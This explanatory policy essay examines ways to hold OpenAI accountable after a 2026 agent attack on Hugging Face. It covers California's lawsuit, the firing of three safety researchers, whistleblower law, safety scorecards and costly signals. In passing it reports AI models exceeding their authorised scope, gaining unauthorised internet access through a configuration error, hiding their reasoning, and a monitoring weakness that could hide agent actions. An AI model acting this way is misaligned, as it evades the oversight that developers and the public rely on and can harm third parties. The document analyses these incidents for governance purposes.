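The lawsuit lets Bonta's office demand emails and test records and question employees under oath. If OpenAI refuses, the judge can order it to comply and punish it if it does not. Apollo is not allowed to publish what an OpenAI engineer tells it without independent evidence or the company's formal attestation. In court, however, the same engineer would have to answer, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge the answer.

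Taxpayers pay the judge's salary, and neither side chooses the judge, although each may reject one judge without giving a reason. Court records in California are public unless a judge seals them, so OpenAI would have to argue for its redactions instead of making them itself. Even a failed lawsuit can inform the public. In the case Elon Musk lost against OpenAI, Zico Kolter testified that the company's safety committee had twice requested a delay.

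A judge would decide the case without a jury, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that this is how claims under the Unfair Competition Law are tried, even when the state seeks penalties. Few judges know much about AI, and this one would hear mainly from experts the two sides had chosen and paid. Each side can look for a favourable expert, much as a bond issuer shops for a rating, but both sides do so openly and can cross-examine each other's experts. The judge could also appoint a neutral expert, which would be sensible here.

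A court is also slow. The first plaintiffs in the lead-paint case sued in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but usually only if the state asks for one and shows that it will probably win. Unlike a regulator, a court cannot investigate whatever seems most dangerous. If OpenAI's greatest risk lay in a model it had tested safely and was about to sell, the court might never consider it in this case.

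### What the court could order

California wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI and its parent would together owe at most $400,000. The firm in the worked example gained $1.1bn by releasing its model immediately, so it could easily ignore a penalty of that size.

The total penalty could be far higher if the judge counted a violation each time someone received a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302m penalty against Johnson & Johnson for about 240,000 violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. In the OpenAI case, if the two defendants together paid $5,000 per violation, 220,000 violations would total $1.1bn.

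The state also asks OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such profits may be hard to identify, since OpenAI says it never meant to sell the main model involved in the attack.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for safety than the money. Reuters reports that Bonta wants the court to ensure that the company tests and develops its models safely. An order that general would leave OpenAI to decide what counts as safe. When Bonta demanded better protection for ChatGPT's users in 2025, he told The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how". That approach will not work if the dispute is about how well OpenAI judges risk. The judge could instead appoint an outside monitor with the right to inspect test environments and report to the court. OpenAI would then pay a reviewer it had not chosen, as factories in Gujarat have done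 since the reform.

### The attorney general's interests

Bonta is an elected Democrat and can gain politically from confronting an unpopular company. He promoted the lawsuit in his weekly newsletter, writing that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. He filed it thirteen days after California's 2026 attorney general election, too late to win votes in that race, but his investigation had been public since September.

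He also has his own record to defend. He approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and in May 2026 Teri Olle of the advocacy group Economic Security California urged him to revisit the agreement, saying it did not protect the public. Winning the lawsuit would help him answer that criticism.

California has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. Its companies attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and half of that was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that he is not protecting the industry, but the state's financial interest could still influence the terms of any settlement.

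The California attorney general's interests matter less than those of a regulator who makes the final decision, because he has to persuade a judge. They matter most when he chooses whom to sue and whether to settle. Other states could act if he were too lenient, and fifteen have jointly demanded information about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

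### What each outcome would establish

If the judge dismissed the case before trial, the public would learn almost nothing about OpenAI's safety, because at that stage the judge assumes the state's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law covers them. Even a trial can end without an answer to the main question, as Musk's did.

A settlement is perhaps more likely, since the S&P and lead-paint cases both ended in one. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggest that a large settlement with Meta in August encouraged state attorneys general to pursue technology companies. Settling could change OpenAI's testing years sooner than a judgment would, but companies usually settle without admitting wrongdoing, and the internal documents might never become public. Bonta could still make some of the facts public by insisting on an agreed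 statement of facts, like the one the Justice Department obtained from S&P.

If OpenAI won at trial, it would mean that California had failed to prove its claims, perhaps because the promises were too vague or the harm too limited. It would not show that the tests were safe. If California won on the deception claim, that would show that the public could not rely on what OpenAI had said about its testing. This would be a good reason to want outside checks on OpenAI's later assurances, but it would not show whether its next model was dangerous.

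The nuisance claim comes closest to the comparison in the worked example, because the judge would have to weigh the danger to the public against the value of the tests. But the judge would not need to ask whether OpenAI gained from taking the risk. Better containment might have cost the company less than the attack did, in which case its commercial interest coincided with the public's and OpenAI misjudged both, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

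A case enforcing the 2025 restructuring conditions would address commercial motives more directly. The conditions require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety issues, so the court would have to ask whether they had also considered profit. Bonta, who signed the agreement for California, sued under consumer protection and nuisance law instead. Those claims are easier to prove because he doesn't need to show what the directors were thinking. If the documents he obtains show that profit influenced a safety decision, he could bring a separate case to enforce the conditions.

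## What employees and the public can check

California's complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees, who can see things outside assessors may miss. But employees risk their jobs, and often valuable shares, if they speak against the company. The public can speak freely about a developer but has much less information.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

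The three had been arguing for models whose reasoning people can read. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a researcher can sometimes catch an agent planning to break a rule. A model that did more of its reasoning unwritten might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that, by August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had proposed that companies agree not to build such models. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal, and that he also shared it, without company secrets, with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators.

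On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. They deny being the source, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

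OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in an open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, adds that OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

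Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He thinks it dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not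 the problem.

Nobody disputes that Balesni and Korbak talked to outsiders, but the two sides disagree about whether any of the three mishandled confidential information. OpenAI has not said publicly what that information was. The disappearing messages might have settled part of the disagreement in either side's favor.

A company can reasonably dismiss someone who leaks a model's design, and it cannot publish the design to prove the leak. But the company could have given the researchers a written explanation. It could also ask the board's Safety and Security Committee, which received their letter, to say publicly, after examining the evidence, whether the evidence supports the company's account.

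Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him, because employees who don't know what he did wrong can't be sure they will avoid it. The researchers also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI signed up METR as one of four assessors, though for a narrow task.

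Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

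If that account is accurate, it is some of the most direct evidence that OpenAI let a commercial deadline override a safety concern. In August, OpenAI answered an earlier letter from the lawmakers' leader, Greg Casar, without mentioning the warnings.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, added to the state's existing whistleblower protections. The table summarises how the old and new protections apply, based on the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the legal analysis in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

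| Who speaks, and to whom | Does California protect it? |
|---|---|
| Any employee reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency | Yes |
| An employee responsible for safety reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, where no law has been broken | Yes, if the danger is "specific and substantial" |
| Another employee reports the same danger | Probably not |
| An employee reports to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, on the same grounds as above |
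| An employee tells an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public | Not expressly |
| A contractor or outside evaluator reports to the attorney general | No |

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the report is true. But SB 53 sets the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as the Illinois law, so an employee who feared that a model would kill 40 people, rather than more than 50, would have to report a violation of the law instead.

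A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own safety framework, so an employee may be able to report a problem without estimating how many people might die. For example, California alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring its framework called for. An employee who had good reason to believe this could have told the attorney general.

The law would help Balesni and Korbak less if OpenAI dismissed them only for talking to METR, because it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Their claim would be stronger if they could show that the concerns they had raised with managers met the law's conditions and contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

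The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, while other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1m. An employee can also sue for damages and ask a judge for a temporary order, which should worry a large company more than the fine.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from any director or officer accused in it. This could have helped the OpenAI directors who testified that Altman had misled them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with requiring developers to provide such a channel and tell employees about their rights. But LawAI points out that the law doesn't expressly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only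 a small team can use the channel.

Other laws go further in some respects. According to LawAI, New York protects contractors as well as employees and covers dangers to even one person. The EU's whistleblower directive protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when danger is imminent. Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

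A law that protected every disclosure would let an employee give a rival a model's design and claim it was a safety warning. California could instead add qualified outside assessors to the list of protected recipients and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors, which would also help employees who want to follow the rules.

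### The July letter

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", put the number at 1,386. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. The signatories chose themselves, so we can infer little from the letter about what the rest of the staff think.

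Many employees of these companies hold shares, which makes the letter more persuasive than one from a rival. At Anthropic, a 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $440,000. But one employee's signature is unlikely to move the price, and a slowdown that applied to every company might protect the leading developers from new competitors. The signatories may therefore have given up less money than their shareholdings suggest, and the greater risk was probably to their careers.

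Jacob Coxon took a clearer financial risk when he resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly about the danger of AI. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. METR's published report on OpenAI's agents had alarmed him and contributed to his resignation.

*Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (Wiblin) argues that these companies fear losing staff who conclude that their employer is in the wrong, and that pressure from employees, journalists and the public can work faster than legislation. But employees do not always use this power for safety. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to help bring Altman back.

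### What outsiders can read

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers usually put this summary in a system card, a document that describes a model and its testing.

A developer must publish any important change to its framework within 30 days and give a reason. Readers need no technical training to compare the old and new rules and notice that the developer has dropped a promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It is much harder for them to tell whether a developer is keeping its remaining promises.

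Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must regularly send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. The reports and summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so the public probably could not see the most relevant documents about a similar attack.

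California's legislature kept incident reports confidential on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. This is persuasive while a security flaw remains open, but much less so a year after the developer has fixed it. The state could publish redacted reports after a delay.

The current requirements may not last. Wiblin says a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Unless federal law imposed similar duties, outsiders would again depend on what companies chose to release.

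Voluntary statements can be hard to interpret. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitoring systems flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A monitor that raised an alarm every hour would have flagged it too. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how many false alarms the systems raise and whether OpenAI had adjusted them to catch this particular attack.

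### Grading the developers

Most people don't have time to read hundreds of pages of frameworks and system cards, so several organisations grade developers for them. The best known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing.

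| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |

No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

The companies neither choose nor pay the graders, which avoids the main problem with bond ratings. But the graders see mostly what the companies publish, so a company can raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming any safer. OpenAI received its C+ seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, when the panel could hardly have known how well OpenAI would monitor its agents.

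Google DeepMind complained about an earlier edition, saying such reports did not reflect all its safety work. That is probably true, though the company could fix much of the problem by publishing more. The institute also has a position to defend, since it has called for a halt to developing superintelligence. Using outside graders reduces this concern, but the institute still chooses the graders and indicators.

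The choice of indicators can change how AI companies rank. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute placed Google well above Meta. Readers should therefore look at the grades for each area and the evidence behind them before relying on the overall grade.

### Did the company give up money?

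Members of the public who cannot judge a safety test can still ask what the company gave up. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A careless developer can say that safety comes first as easily as a careful one can. A sacrifice is more informative, but only if a careful company would find it worthwhile and a careless one would not. Michael Spence described this kind of costly signal in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can learn about workers' ability from a qualification because less able workers find it harder to obtain.

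In the worked example, waiting would leave the firm's owners $1.1bn worse off. A firm that waited anyway might care about the public, but it might also expect the delay to win customers, please regulators or prevent lawsuits. If those benefits came to more than $1.1bn, a firm that cared only about its owners would wait too.

OpenAI took several steps in 2026 that seem to have cost it something.

| What OpenAI did | What it gave up | Why a selfish company might do the same |
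|---|---|---|
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August | Progress on models it planned to release | Another attack could bring lawsuits |
| Paused training of its most capable models in late September | About a week of training | The same, with investigations already under way |
| Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new product | Customers avoid agents that exceed their instructions |
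| Ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 | A chance to raise money from the public | Investors might pay more once the investigations are over |
| Moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work | Faster work on products | Customers want secure systems |

The last two rows come from TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, which reports that OpenAI cited safety concerns as a reason for not listing its shares this year.

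The September pause was probably a weaker signal than it first appeared. OpenAI stopped training after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 23 October, the company said that training had resumed at the start of the month, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Six days later, the House Democrats were still asking it to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight. A brief pause may have been enough to fix the fault, but OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

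Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent like that could attack a stranger's network, but it could also delete a customer's files, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to sell it. Its interests may simply have coincided with the public's. OpenAI would have sent a stronger signal by withholding a model that customers found reliable and that endangered only other people.

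Almost any precaution also reduces the risk of a lawsuit, so it would be unfair to give a company no credit whenever it had a second motive. Sacrifices that a company does not advertise deserve more weight, since they cannot have been meant to improve its image. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested are a possible example, because Kolter gave the details in testimony, though their cost is unknown.

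OpenAI could make its pauses easier to judge by publishing an estimate of the revenue each one cost. Any developer could also announce, before testing a model, which results would stop its release. These steps would make it harder to present a decision made for commercial reasons as a sacrifice for safety. Neither would prove that the model was safe, since a company can give up a lot of money and still underestimate the risk.

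### Whom people trust

Polls suggest that Americans do not want companies to judge themselves. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, and asked who should run AI safety tests and evaluations. Independent experts were the most popular choice, at 72 per cent.

Americans are also doubtful about government. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively.

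Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions. "Independent experts" is also an attractive phrase that could describe METR, a university professor or a consulting firm that the developer pays. A more useful poll would ask whether people would trust an expert the company had chosen, and whether they would answer differently if the government had chosen the expert.

### Citizens' assemblies

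A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people time to learn about a question before they answer it. Organisers select members by lottery, usually adjusting the result so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts, question them and then make recommendations.

In 2023, Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised the People's Panel on AI. Eleven members of the public followed events held around the Bletchley Park summit and discussed what they heard. They recommended that citizens have a continuing role in governing AI. The government had no duty to act on their advice, and eleven people cannot represent a country's opinions precisely.

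Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery, so they are unlikely to own much of a developer or to want a job there, and they have fewer conflicts of interest than most other possible judges. But whoever runs the assembly chooses the question and the experts, and can influence the answer. An assembly organised by a developer would have the same weakness as an auditor the developer had picked.

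The main objection is that the public lacks access and expertise. An assembly that had studied the subject for a few weekends could not have worked out whether the delay in the worked example would cut the risk by 0.03 points or by 0.1. But estimating a risk is a different task from deciding how much of it to accept. Members could understand a choice between releasing a useful model now and waiting three months to reduce the chance of a disaster, and they would be among the people who bore the consequences.

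Members of an assembly would still need an honest estimate from someone else. The EU's AI Office could supply one by sharing its evaluation results with them under confidentiality rules. Similarly, jurors in a trade secrets case may see documents that the public cannot and must reach a decision without being experts.
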